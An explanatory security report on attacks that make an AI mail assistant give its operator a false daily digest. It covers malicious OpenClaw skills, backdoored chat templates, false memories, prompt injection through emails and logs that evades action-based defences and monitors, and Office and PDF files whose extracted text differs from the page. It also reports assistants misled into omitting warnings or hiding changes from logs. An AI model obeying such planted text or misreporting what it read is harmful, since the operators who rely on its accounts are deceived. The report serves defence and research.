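An OpenClaw add-on, called a skill, is a folder containing written instructions for the model and sometimes scripts. OpenClaw loads the instructions at the start of a session and treats them as if the operator had written them. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the installation process had no signature check to show that a skill was unchanged since its author published it. In a separate investigation, MITRE (2026) reported that skills run with all of the agent's privileges and can write directly to its persistent memory.

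A malicious skill can manipulate the bookkeeper's digest through its instructions or its scripts. Instructions to treat bank notices as clutter work only if the model follows them. Scripts can interfere with the messages or the assistant's files directly, regardless of what the model does. If the skill's code also escapes the assistant's environment, it may be able to tamper with the mail program on the same computer. The bookkeeper would then need another device to check the mailbox.

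One skill on OpenClaw's public registry used the assistant to give operators false information. It claimed to supply data from Yahoo Finance, but Suwansathit and colleagues found that it had no financial functions. Its instructions led the assistant to tell the operator, as if giving routine setup advice, that the skill needed an extra program, which was malware. This is much simpler than quietly editing a digest, but it also exploits the operator's trust in the assistant.

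Conscia reports that researchers found 341 malicious skills, or 12% of the registry, and that later scans found more than 800. Most of the original 341 delivered a program that steals data from Macs. Attackers with this kind of access apparently found stealing passwords more immediately useful than controlling what the operator saw.

A skill's download count is a poor guide to whether it is safe. O'Reilly published a harmless test skill that contacted his server when someone ran it. According to MITRE's investigation, the skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour by exploiting flaws in the registry. According to MITRE's ATLAS, 16 users downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours. The larger figure apparently came from an inflated download counter, which could have persuaded others that the skill was well tested.

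Operators who run a model on their own machine may also download a compromised model file. Researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe altered the chat template, the part of the file that arranges a conversation before the model reads it. The altered template stayed inactive until a chosen trigger appeared, then added the attacker's instructions. MITRE reports that in tests on 18 models from seven families, the researchers manipulated responses and redirected the agents' tools. The attack didn't change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so checking them would have found nothing wrong.

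### Browser extensions

A browser extension is a small program that a person adds to a web browser. Many extensions, including translators and ad blockers, need permission to read and change the pages their user visits. If the bookkeeper reads the digest in a browser, an extension with that permission can delete or reword the bank's line or add a new one, much as URLZone edited bank balances. It can also change the bookkeeper's question before the assistant receives it. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the browser has already decrypted the page.

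An attacker who edits the page controls exactly which words the operator sees, without relying on a model to interpret injected instructions. But the edit affects only that browser. The provider's copy of the conversation remains correct, so opening the same chat on a phone would expose the change. This check would not work if the attacker controlled the gateway. A phone is a better choice than a second laptop because some browsers copy their extensions to every computer where the owner signs in.

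A flaw in the chat page can give an attacker similar powers without an extension. Researchers at Cybernews got Lenovo's customer service chatbot to produce an answer containing code that a browser would run, and the site saved it in the chat history. When a human support agent opened the transcript, the code ran in the agent's browser and sent the researchers the session cookie that kept the agent logged in. The researchers didn't alter the transcript, but code running in a page can generally change its text too.

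MITRE's *Manipulate User LLM Chat History* describes attackers deleting or editing old messages to hide their activity. They need either the victim's login tokens or direct access to the chat interface, and a malicious extension may have both. Many chat interfaces load the history only when the user opens a conversation, so later changes may not appear until the user reopens it.

### False memories

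Many assistants store notes about their users and add them to later conversations. A note might record that the bookkeeper prefers short digests, or that Harrow Timber is a regular supplier. MITRE's *Memory* points out that users create these notes through ordinary conversation, so an attacker can create them through prompt injection. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) warns that the assistant then treats the planted note as the user's own preference.

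A false note changes what the model treats as important or true, but it can't change the mailbox or the assistant's software. If the note records that the bookkeeper has already confirmed Harrow Timber's new account, the model may leave out the bank's warning because the matter seems settled. As with any injected instruction, the attacker still depends on the model's judgement, but the attack can work on any morning because the model reads the note again each day. The note remains even if someone deletes the email that planted it.

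The security company Radware demonstrated this kind of persistence in ChatGPT. Its researchers sent an email to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT. When the user later asked for help with the inbox, ChatGPT read the email and followed its instructions, although the user had never opened it. MITRE reports that the researchers could also plant memories telling ChatGPT to look up a particular email in later conversations and follow its instructions. An attacker could use one such memory to deliver further instructions. Radware was trying to collect private data, so the test doesn't measure how often a false memory would remove a warning from a digest.

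HiddenLayer, another security company, achieved something similar in OpenClaw with a malicious web page. The page led the assistant to run a script that added instructions to its future system prompts, and the researchers could then send new commands from a remote server. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web pages, user commands and the output of skills in the same way, without expiry dates or trust levels, so nothing marked text from a stranger's website as less trustworthy than the operator's own commands.

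Recording where each memory came from would help, as would deleting old entries automatically. Some assistants, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, also show the operator what they have saved. A bookkeeper would probably spot a note about ignoring the bank, but might mistake a vaguer one about keeping routine notices out of the digest for a preference they had forgotten expressing.

### Why logs and assurances do not settle the matter

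Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant whether it left anything out. If an intruder's code removed the bank's email before the assistant called the model, the model never received it, so it may reply that the digest covers everything important. That may be true of the 39 messages it did receive. If the code edits the model's output instead, it can edit this reply too.

MITRE's *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation* covers attacks that shape an answer's wording, links, citations and document details to make it look trustworthy. A confident tone or a list of sources is therefore little reason to trust an answer. A citation is useful only if the operator finds the original source without relying on the assistant.

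The assistant's logs are also unreliable when the attacker controls the software that writes them. Even an attacker who controls only the assistant's instructions may be able to keep evidence out of the logs. In an exercise in MITRE's catalogue, researchers planted instructions in a coding assistant's settings file. The assistant then added the researchers' code to a project without mentioning it in its replies, which according to MITRE also kept the change out of the logs.

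A log entry showing that the assistant fetched 40 messages but sent only 39 to the model would be good evidence of a fault or an attack. A clean log is much weaker evidence of safety, and how weak depends on what the attacker can access. Someone who has only planted a false memory may have no access to the log files, so a record of the full request to the model could reveal the false memory. An intruder with administrator rights can rewrite that record, unless a copy exists somewhere the assistant cannot reach.

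### Hardening the assistant

Everyone who can give the assistant orders has to be authenticated. A control page is safest when it accepts connections only from the operator's machine. If it must be reachable from elsewhere, it should require every visitor to log in. The assistant also needs a reliable way to check message senders against its list of permitted users. Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 advisories in which OpenClaw's adapters identified people by names that users could change. On Nextcloud Talk, a stranger could pass the check by taking a permitted user's display name. The developers fixed this by accepting only the permanent account identifier.

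Isolation limits how far an intruder can get. The technology editor James Wilson told Krebs on Security that he would not be comfortable running such agents without precautions such as a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one), an isolated network and strict firewall rules. The separation also depended on how the operator had configured the container, because OpenClaw did not enforce it. Good isolation makes it more likely that the bookkeeper's ordinary mail program still displays messages accurately, but an isolated assistant can still produce a false digest.

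An add-on that was safe when vetted can become malicious in a later update. In 2025 somebody published a tool for sending email through Postmark, an email service, under a name that made it look official. MITRE reports that the early versions worked properly, and that after the tool passed 1,000 downloads a week, its publisher made it secretly copy every email to an outside address. Official software can also be compromised. In July 2025 an attacker slipped destructive instructions into a release of Amazon's own coding extension, and they failed to run only because of a syntax error. Operators are safer if they use few add-ons, keep them at fixed versions and review each update before installing it, although waiting to update also delays security fixes.

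Giving the assistant its own login, which can read the mailbox but not delete or send anything, protects the original messages. An intruder who steals that login cannot remove the bank's warning from the mailbox, and the bookkeeper can cancel that login without losing access to everything else. MITRE also recommends tighter permissions and separating the agent's components, after finding in its investigation that a single OpenClaw agent read untrusted material and carried out powerful actions using the same memory.

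Measures against data theft may leave the operator's view unprotected. Krebs on Security describes the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", three features that together make an agent vulnerable to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Cutting off external communication removes the third, but a compromised assistant could still give its operator an inaccurate digest.

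Updating the software after a break-in closes the flaw but doesn't cancel stolen passwords or remove planted instructions. The operator needs to replace every credential the assistant held, using a different device, and reinstall the program from a clean copy. Restoring the old memory and skills without checking them could bring the attacker's instructions back.

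## How can someone who only sends a message change what the assistant reports?

An attacker inside the assistant can delete the bank's line from the digest directly. A thief who knows only the bookkeeper's email address has to send text that changes how the model interprets the night's mail, so that it leaves the line out. In experiments, such text misled an older model very often and newer models sometimes. Some of the most promising defences against prompt injection miss this attack because they check the agent's actions, and writing a false summary requires no unusual action.

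### How one message can affect the whole digest

Suppose the thief's email arrives at 02:20, six minutes after the change of account number. It looks like an ordinary supplier notice with a few extra sentences meant for the assistant. At 07:00 the model receives the email, the bookkeeper's instruction and the other 39 messages as one sequence. It writes the digest a piece at a time, and each piece can depend on anything in the sequence, including the thief's sentences.

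To summarise 40 messages in five lines, the model has to rank the messages, pick out the details that matter and decide how strongly to word them. These are matters of judgement, so even a slight influence can change the result. The crudest method is to tell the model to leave something out. The thief can also claim authority, for example by disguising the text as a note from the firm's IT department, or imitate the formatting around the messages so that the model treats the thief's words as a conclusion somebody has already reached. The thief can even avoid giving any instruction and just offer an innocent explanation for the new account number.

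Commercial services have had this weakness. *ChatGPT* (Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a paper on hidden instructions in scientific manuscripts, describes a test by Lian and colleagues, who put instructions in Word documents and uploaded them to seven major AI platforms. One clear sentence in the middle of a document could suppress the answer, bias it or replace the summary the user had asked for.

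### Why checks on actions miss it

Because attackers will sometimes fool the model, many recent defences put a separate program between the model and its tools to block any tool call that breaks a policy, such as a payment to an unknown account. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested one of these defences, Progent, on a small open model. Progent cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and text written specifically to get round it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. However, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%.

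Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that develops agent-security tools, and their results have not been peer reviewed. They do acknowledge that controlling an assistant's actions does not stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary. They add that CaMeL, another well-known defence that controls actions, explicitly excludes this problem from its goals.

The scoring of such experiments can also hide the problem. In the test's calendar and office tasks, no attack succeeded, even without Progent. In one example, an agent summarising a day's appointments ignored a planted instruction to send an email. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the planted action. If the agent had left an appointment out of its summary but sent no email, the attack would still have counted as a failure.

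Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, wrote 90 test cases in which an attacker corrupts the task the agent is already doing. In one, a buyer's evidence in a dispute claims a refund of $1,074.99, although the platform's order record authorises $899.99. The agent has to issue a refund either way, so a rule about which tools it may use doesn't prevent the overpayment. Attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time with no defence and 15.4% with a policy on tool calls.

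A defence that detected and removed suspicious text did better, but mainly against text that told the agent what outcome to pursue. Those attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time, compared with 12.1% for text that made a false claim about the current situation, such as the size of the authorised refund. These figures are for tampered tasks, not summaries, although in 38 of the 90 cases the damage was in free text, such as the body of an email. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a review of attacks on AI research assistants, likewise finds that defences built to separate instructions from data fail against manipulative text that contains no instructions.

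Zhang and colleagues therefore count planted text as an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. A buyer can say why they want a refund but can't set the amount. Similarly, a supplier can announce a late delivery by email but has no say in whether the bank's warning appears in the digest. This definition covers innocent-looking explanations as well as direct orders, which is an advantage over searching for commands. But it works only when somebody has specified which source has the right to decide each question. Zhang and colleagues included that information in every request, but the instruction "most important first" doesn't provide it.

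### The log study

The most detailed measurements of summaries come from computer security. Security teams keep logs of the traffic reaching their systems, and some now use a model to summarise them. Attackers write part of these logs, because a log records things like the username a visitor typed or the web address they requested. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested whether text in those fields could mislead a model about the attack the log had recorded.

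Each condition used 200 generated log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing or attempts to break into a database. Each of these 120 had hostile text added to one field, and the other 80 were left unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had to label the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Combining these three tasks with four kinds of hostile text and four levels of defence gave 48 conditions.

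Pandey and Bhujang used two main measures. The suppression rate is the share of malicious entries that the model labelled benign. The second, broader measure is the injection success rate. The table gives this rate for summaries, where it is the share of outputs that accepted the planted instruction, omitted the attack or ended with a benign judgement despite contrary evidence in the log.

| Defence | Direct order | False authority | Imitated structure | Imitation of encoded text |
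|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 49% | 96% | 0% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 5% | 44% | 75% | 0% |
| Marking plus a keyword filter | 15% | 35% | 27% | 0% |
| Marking plus fixed output templates | 0% | 24% | 38% | 0% |

Text that imitated the log's structure or an analyst's conclusion succeeded in 96% of summaries produced without defenses. The suppression rate in that condition was zero because the model left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, without explicitly labeling it "benign". Pandey and Bhujang point out that a monitor looking only for such labels would have missed nearly every success.

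That zero may be misleading. In the paper's example of a successful attack, the summary describes an obvious database attack as routine traffic "classified as benign". The paper defines the suppression rate only for the labelling task, so for summaries the rate probably counts only formal labels and ignores the word "benign" in running text. A simple search for that word might have caught some of the false summaries.

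The study also included no malicious entries without hostile text, which would have shown how often GPT-4o mini overlooks an attack unprompted. The last column is a reasonable substitute. Text made to look encoded had no effect under any defence, so the model evidently didn't omit attacks routinely. The imitated structure very likely caused the 96% result.

None of the defences solved the problem. When the fields were explicitly marked as data, not instructions, three quarters of the imitations still worked. Adding a keyword filter brought the rate down to 27%. The templates prevented the model from writing free text, but it still misread the log and chose a harmless-sounding template 38% of the time. With only 120 entries per condition, the difference between 27% and 38% could be chance. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, templates had the lowest rate, 11.8% compared with 26.6% with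 no defence.

Summaries were more vulnerable than the other tasks. For labels, the most effective text was a false claim of authority, which got 68% of malicious entries past the undefended model and between 15% and 33% past the defended one. Direct orders never worked on labels. For recommendations, the highest rate was 39%. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that summaries are an easier target because writing one involves choices about what to emphasise, what to omit and how to express uncertainty, while a label is a single choice.

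In the log study, the hostile text and the evidence of the attack were in the same entry, so the results show that a sender can get a model to misdescribe the sender's own message. The thief wants to keep someone else's message, the bank's warning, out of the bookkeeper's digest. That may be harder, because the warning is still intact elsewhere in the request. But getting the model to misdescribe the thief's own message could be enough. A request to pay into a new account might appear in the digest as a routine update that the supplier has already confirmed.

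Pandey and Bhujang tested only one model, a small one from 2024, and only on synthetic logs. Such results go out of date quickly. A simple simulator they built from earlier published findings predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time on undefended labels, but the real model's rate was zero.

### What newer models do

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite on security alerts from a simulated company. Either model could close an alert as harmless, and human analysts would then never see it. Fixed text that read like an instruction hardly ever worked. It made flash-lite close one extra case and Gemini 4 none.

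An attacker who could try again did much better. Canale had another model write text for the fields an attacker controls, check whether the alert had closed, and revise the text if it hadn't. Excluding cases that flash-lite closed without an attack, this attacker succeeded against flash-lite in 22% of cases on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Against Gemini 4, it succeeded in 17% of 24 cases, or about four, on the first attempt, and three more attempts added no successes. The text that worked gave cover stories, which are plausible reasons for the suspicious activity. Telling a model to treat everything it reads as data does little to prevent this, because a cover story can mislead the model without giving it any instructions.

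The thief can't see whether an email has changed the bookkeeper's digest, but they could test emails on their own account with the same assistant. They can also send more than one email. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, which show that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

Ordinary error was a bigger problem than manipulation in some of Canale's tests. With no hostile text, the models wrongly closed alerts for 31% to 44% of the attacks found by the earlier stages, removing them from the analysts' queue. To address this, Canale used a fixed rule to send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model close the others only if it reported high confidence.

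In the first three simulations of the complete system, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of what the model concluded. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, though it lost four attacks in three further simulations. The persistent attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time, partly because each attack had set off more than one alert. The logs were simulated and Canale counted closed alerts, so the results don't show how often a current model would write a false summary.

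### The Gemini cases

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used their own accounts to attack Google's Gemini assistants. In most of their demonstrations, they put the hostile text in the title of a calendar invitation. Gemini read the title along with the rest of the calendar when the user asked about upcoming events. In one case, Gemini later recommended a crowdfunding project and supplied a link. In another, Google Assistant read out abuse from the invitation, whose text included an invented medical diagnosis. Both answers were fabrications in the sense used here, and neither required any tool beyond the calendar lookup the user requested.

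Nassi and colleagues also list phishing and disinformation among the possible outcomes, but the evidence for these is thinner. They did not build a phishing page, but they argue that the method behind the crowdfunding link could also display a link to a fake login page, and that people may trust a link more when it comes from Google's assistant. This argument seems right, and they rate the risk as very high. For disinformation, they rely on an earlier blog post whose author planted false material in Gemini's long-term memory.

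One assessment rates the risk of disinformation as low because it treats disinformation as a minor psychological harm with negligible financial effect. That may be fair for somebody chatting with an assistant at home, but one false sentence about an account number can cost a bookkeeper's firm the full amount of an invoice.

The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. In a statement that June, Google said it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter link handling, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. It said all users had these protections before the paper came out. A confirmation doesn't help with a false summary, because there is no action to confirm. Link handling can remove a phishing link but leaves a false sentence in place. Of the three, only the classifiers could catch a false summary, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests, detection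 was weakest against false claims.

In July 2025 the security researcher Marco Figueroa showed that text hidden from an email's recipient could make Gemini add a false security warning to its summary of the email. The warning was that the recipient's password had been compromised, and it included a phone number to call. Using a phone number helps the attacker because a filter for suspicious links would not remove it. Google said it had seen no evidence of attackers using the method and that it was still rolling out some of its defences.

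It is unclear how well these attacks would work on Gemini now. The short form of Google's statement in the paper mentions extensive internal testing but gives no success rates. Nassi and colleagues estimate that good defences would reduce the phishing risk to medium and the disinformation risk to very low. They judged how much expertise and equipment an attacker would then need, but did not repeat the attacks.

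### Design patterns that limit the damage

Because no filter is fully reliable, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text. The paper describes six designs and applies them to ten kinds of software, including an email assistant. Their main aim is to stop hostile text from triggering harmful actions, so most of them do less to protect a digest. The table applies each design to the bookkeeper's mail.

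| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile email can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, because the model reads no mail | The model can't summarise anything |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any mail | Change any line of the digest | Later actions can't depend on what the mail contains |
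| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each message and gives a restricted answer, which ordinary code combines | Misstate its own category or urgency | Somebody has to choose the categories in advance |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads the mail | Change any text the second model writes | The planning model can't respond to the mail directly |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program for the task before reading any mail | Change any text a model writes while the program runs | The whole task has to fit a program written in advance |
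| Context-minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Change any line, because the mail is still there | The answer can't adapt to how the user phrased the request |

Plan-then-execute protects an assistant's actions but not the content it produces. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sends today's schedule to the user's boss. An attacker's calendar entry can't add a step to the plan, but it can change the email that the boss receives. The dual LLM pattern has the same weakness, since an attacker can still influence the model that reads the mail.

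Map-reduce offers the bookkeeper the most protection. In the paper's example, a shopping assistant reads each product review separately and reduces it to fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", and ordinary code combines the results. A malicious review can misstate its own content but can't affect how the assistant reads any other review. The fixed categories are essential because, if each call returned free text and another model merged it into a digest, the hostile text could be carried into the digest.

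This design would give each of the 40 messages a category and an urgency score, and the thief's email could not change the score of the bank's warning. The digest would be less informative, perhaps "Bank, security notice, urgent" with no mention of Harrow Timber. But if the digest has room for only five items, the thief can still push the warning out by sending five emails that the model scores as more urgent.

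Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest another design in the paper for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The model selects passages from the official leaflet, and the software displays them unchanged. This prevents alteration and fabrication, but the model could still omit a passage, such as one about who should not take the medicine. A digest made of original sentences would have the same strength and weakness, and it would be clumsier to read than one in the model's own words.

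Asking the model to cite its sources helps less. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that shoppers would have to check the quoted reviews themselves, and that the quotations might not explain why the assistant passed over another product. A bookkeeper could use citations to check the five lines in the digest, but no citation would point to the missing bank warning.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reason through their examples and don't measure success rates, so we don't know how large the benefit is or how much usefulness is lost. For the bookkeeper, the simplest protection is probably a version of Canale's fixed rule, in which ordinary code puts every message from the bank at the top of the digest, in the bank's own words, before the model reads anything. The code would have to verify the sender, not just the displayed name, or the thief could use the rule to put a forged message at the top.

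## How can a file show a person one thing and the assistant another?

A thief can mislead the assistant with an attached file without having to persuade it of anything, because the assistant and the bookkeeper may not see the same content. Excel shows the bookkeeper a spreadsheet as a page on the screen, while the assistant usually receives text that an extractor has pulled from the file. The extractor may drop, reorder or misread things the bookkeeper can see. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) calls such a difference an extraction divergence. Li built five kinds of valid Office file that exploit it, and each of the eight AI products in the study was misled by at least one kind.

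The weakness is older than language models. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) traces it to PDF Mirage, a 2017 attack that made online services extract different text from a PDF than a person would see on the page.

### Why the assistant doesn't see the page

A Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a compressed archive of smaller files that hold text, formatting and layout separately. The Office program combines them into a page. An AI product could do the same and give the model a picture of each page, but most extract the text instead, which Li estimates is about a hundred times cheaper.

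The vendors' help pages explain some of this. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, ChatGPT extracts the text from Word and PowerPoint files and usually hands spreadsheets to a Python program. Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* explains that Claude receives only the text of documents that aren't PDFs. Claude can also look at the pages of PDFs under 100 pages, but it gets only the text of those over 1,000. The article doesn't explain what Claude receives from PDFs between those lengths. According to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can read the images in a PDF attached to a chat, but may not receive them if the operator saves the same PDF as a project file.

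### The three choices an extractor makes

An extractor may read all of a file or only parts of it. Word stores footers and footnotes apart from the main text, so an extractor that reads only the main text misses them, even though they are printed on the page. An extractor that reads a whole PowerPoint file passes on speaker notes and hidden slides, which the audience never sees.

Extractors also differ in whether they apply the file's display rules. In Li's example, a cell in a budget spreadsheet stores the number 1,000,000, but its number format makes Excel divide by a thousand and add a dollar sign, so a person sees $1,000. Many extractors return the stored number. A manager could therefore approve a budget of $1,000 while an assistant summarising the same file reports a budget of a million.

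Accountants have a legitimate use for this format, which is to show large amounts in thousands. Under a heading such as "in thousands of dollars", a reader who sees 1,000 knows that the real amount is a million, which matches the stored number. The attack works by leaving the heading out. Even with the heading, a model that receives the stored 1,000,000 might take it to be in thousands and report a billion.

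Finally, the extractor has to put the text in order. A PowerPoint slide is a set of boxes at various positions, and the file format doesn't define the order in which to read them. People read along the rows, but an extractor may follow the order in which the file lists the boxes or sort them by their exact coordinates. An attacker can change both the listed order and the coordinates without visibly changing the slide.

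### What ten extractors did

Li tested ten widely used open-source extractors. Li first analyzed the source code of several to find which parts of a file they could read, then put a unique marker word in each place that can hold text, ran the extractors and searched their output for the markers. In 31 of these places, or channels, at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees.

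| Format | Hidden from people but extracted | Visible but dropped | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 10 | 1 | Speaker notes and hidden slides extracted |
| Word | 4 | 8 | Headers, footers and footnotes dropped |
| Excel | 5 | 3 | Hidden rows and sheets extracted, chart text dropped |
| Total | 19 | 12 | |

Reading more of the file doesn't make an extractor's output match what a person sees. Apache Tika dropped only one visible channel across the three formats, but it passed on 15 hidden ones. On Word files, python-docx passed on one hidden channel and dropped six visible ones. To match the page, an extractor has to work out which content is visible.

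Extractors also often got the other two choices wrong. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned 1,000,000 for the cell that displays $1,000, and only Tika applied the cell's format. Four of the five PowerPoint extractors scrambled a simple slide with two rows of two boxes.

Li presents this as the first systematic study of the problem in Office files. That is debatable, because about three months earlier *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) examined what valid Office files supply to language models.

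### Five files and eight products

Li made a file for each of five attacks:

- A compliance report contained a hidden sentence claiming a security certification that the organisation didn't have.
- A pump manual gave the maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, only in the page footer.
- A spreadsheet displayed $1,000 and stored 1,000,000.
- A contract slide read "Contractor indemnifies Client", but extractors that ordered the boxes differently produced "Client indemnifies Contractor".
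- An audit report showed the word "authorized", with a hidden "un" in front of it.

In October 2026, Li gave the files to four chat assistants and four coding agents, which are assistants that can write and run code. Li asked the chat assistants to summarise each file and gave the agents a task suited to it. An attack succeeded if the assistant adopted the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy. The table shows successes out of ten trials.

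| Product | Overall | Number format | Hidden claim | Altered word | Dropped footer | Reversed clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (chat) | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI (agent) | 86% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Codex (agent) | 82% | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Claude (chat) | 80% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (chat) | 80% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
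| ChatGPT (chat) | 40% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Code (agent) | 24% | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Antigravity (agent) | 22% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| All products | 64% | 88% | 65% | 61% | 58% | 50% |

The 64% is not the chance that an arbitrary malicious file would work. Li used only a few files per attack, so ten successes out of ten mostly show that a product handles the same file the same way each time. The footer results for the chat assistants also need some caution, because a short summary might omit a pressure limit that the extractor had read. The paper gives no results for clean files in these products, which would show how often that happens.

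A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence that extraction is the cause. Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only the extracted text and asked a neutral question, such as the total due on an invoice. The experiment covered every attack except the reversed clause, whose effect depends on the extractor. All three models gave the false answer in all ten trials of each attack when given the misleading text, and always answered correctly when given text from a clean version of the file. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the million against the individual items, but they added up because the extractor had returned those unscaled too.

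Li concludes that success depends on how the file reaches the model, not on which model reads it. The success rates for the two Anthropic products fit this conclusion, at 80% for the Claude chat assistant and 24% for Claude Code, although the two also received different prompts. Codex and Copilot CLI relied on standard extraction. Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the files and inspected their parts, and Antigravity sometimes reported that the cell stored one number and displayed another.

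But a model that can choose its own tools also affects how the file is read. Li tried the same attacks in Notion, a document application that lets users pick a model. The attacks succeeded every time with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and never with Grok 4.6. All the models started from extracted text, but Grok also ran a vision model on the rendered page.

### PDFs have the same problem

A PDF stores the shapes to draw on the page separately from the characters they represent, so that search and screen readers work. The two don't have to match, so a page can display "SAFE" while software that extracts the text returns "FRAUD". Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways to make a PDF's extracted text differ from its page and tested them on seven commercial AI services. Between 12 and 21 methods worked on each service. Liu and Ming counted a method as working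 if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, but most of those that worked did so at least eight times. In 1,260 runs with clean versions of the documents, no service produced the false content.

A service can also change how it reads a file without telling the operator. None of the 25 methods worked on Gemini's web chat with documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked when Liu and Ming padded the document to 120 pages. Gemini apparently read pictures of the pages in the shorter documents and switched to extracted text for the longer one, perhaps to save money. That would also explain why every attack failed in a short PDF while all of Li's attacks in Office files worked on the same product, although the two studies tested it months apart.

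### Why scanners don't flag these files

None of Li's five files contains an instruction for a prompt-injection detector to find. Three of them also have no hidden text, because the footer, the number and the contract clause are all visible on the page. The files also contain no harmful code, which is what malware scanners look for.

Flagging the features that the attacks use would raise too many false alarms. Li looked for these features in 2,229 real files, mostly from government sources. Speaker notes appeared in 71% of the presentations and footers in 56% of the Word documents. About 7% of the spreadsheets had a number format that materially changed a value, and about 7% of the Word documents had hidden text.

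Filters for hidden text catch only some of the methods. Liu and Ming tested OpenDataLoader, an extractor advertised as having such filters, and it blocked 3 of their 11 ways of hiding text in a PDF. Kimi's service mostly removed hidden paragraphs but often missed a few hidden characters added to a visible line. Liu and Ming also built a scanner that recognises all 25 of their own constructions in under a third of a second per file. But it raised high-confidence font alarms on 6.8% of ordinary academic papers, and all 30 they checked by hand had harmless causes. They recommend using the scanner to pick out files for a closer look.

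### Prism

Li's defence, Prism, is meant to give the model the same text a person would see. Most of what an Office program displays follows from published rules, so Prism applies those rules to the file without drawing the page. It collects all the text, discards whatever the program would hide, converts stored numbers to their displayed form and puts the pieces in order. This takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document, compared with 63 for markitdown, a popular extractor from Microsoft.

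The rules can't resolve every case. Suppose a Word document contains the sentence "the contract is valid" and a floating text box with the word "not". The program that draws the page determines whether the box appears in the middle of the sentence. Prism passes such cases to a slower component, which draws the document with both LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look and has a vision model read the two pictures. If the readings agree, Prism uses them; otherwise, it marks the passage as ambiguous.

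The slower route takes about 12 seconds per document. Li estimates that 4% of spreadsheets and 21% of Word documents would need it, along with almost every presentation, since slides consist of positioned boxes. A small building firm could easily process a night's attachments at that speed, but a company that indexes a million presentations might find it too slow.

Prism corrected all five of the original attacks. Li then made 28 more files using the four attacks that don't depend on layout. All 84 of the three models' answers were false when they received markitdown's text, and none were when they received Prism's. The slower component recovered the correct reading order for all 14 test slides that had a single clear one, including 8 attacks.

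These results are promising, but Li wrote both the attacks and the defence, and the 28 files use methods that Prism was designed to handle. The fast component doesn't yet cover chart text in spreadsheets or the content of presentations. In a separate test, it missed text half a point high, which is far too small to read. The slower component doesn't use Microsoft Office, so LibreOffice and Quick Look could agree and still differ from what the bookkeeper sees, and Li acknowledges that their agreement is no guarantee.

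Prism can also check an existing extractor's output instead of replacing it. In that mode it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files, or 2.6%. Some of the five contained real differences, such as text outside the visible slide. To keep false alarms low, this mode ignores changes in the order of whole lines, so it could miss a reversed contract clause if each box is a separate line.

Giving the model pictures of every page would avoid most of these gaps but cost more. The model could still obey an instruction that is legible in the picture. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) found that larger type and sharper images each raised the success rate of one such attack by over 25 percentage points. The coarsest images gave more protection, but the model also answered ordinary questions about the documents less accurately.

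### When the person sees the dangerous version

In Li's files, the person sees the harmless version and the assistant reads the false one. The security company LayerX demonstrated the reverse with a web page. A font normally draws the letter that the page stores, but a custom font can draw any shape for any letter. Visitors saw instructions that promised a hidden extra in a video game but would have given an attacker control of their computer. An assistant would read the stored text, which was harmless fan fiction and a stretch of apparent gibberish that the font turned into the instructions.

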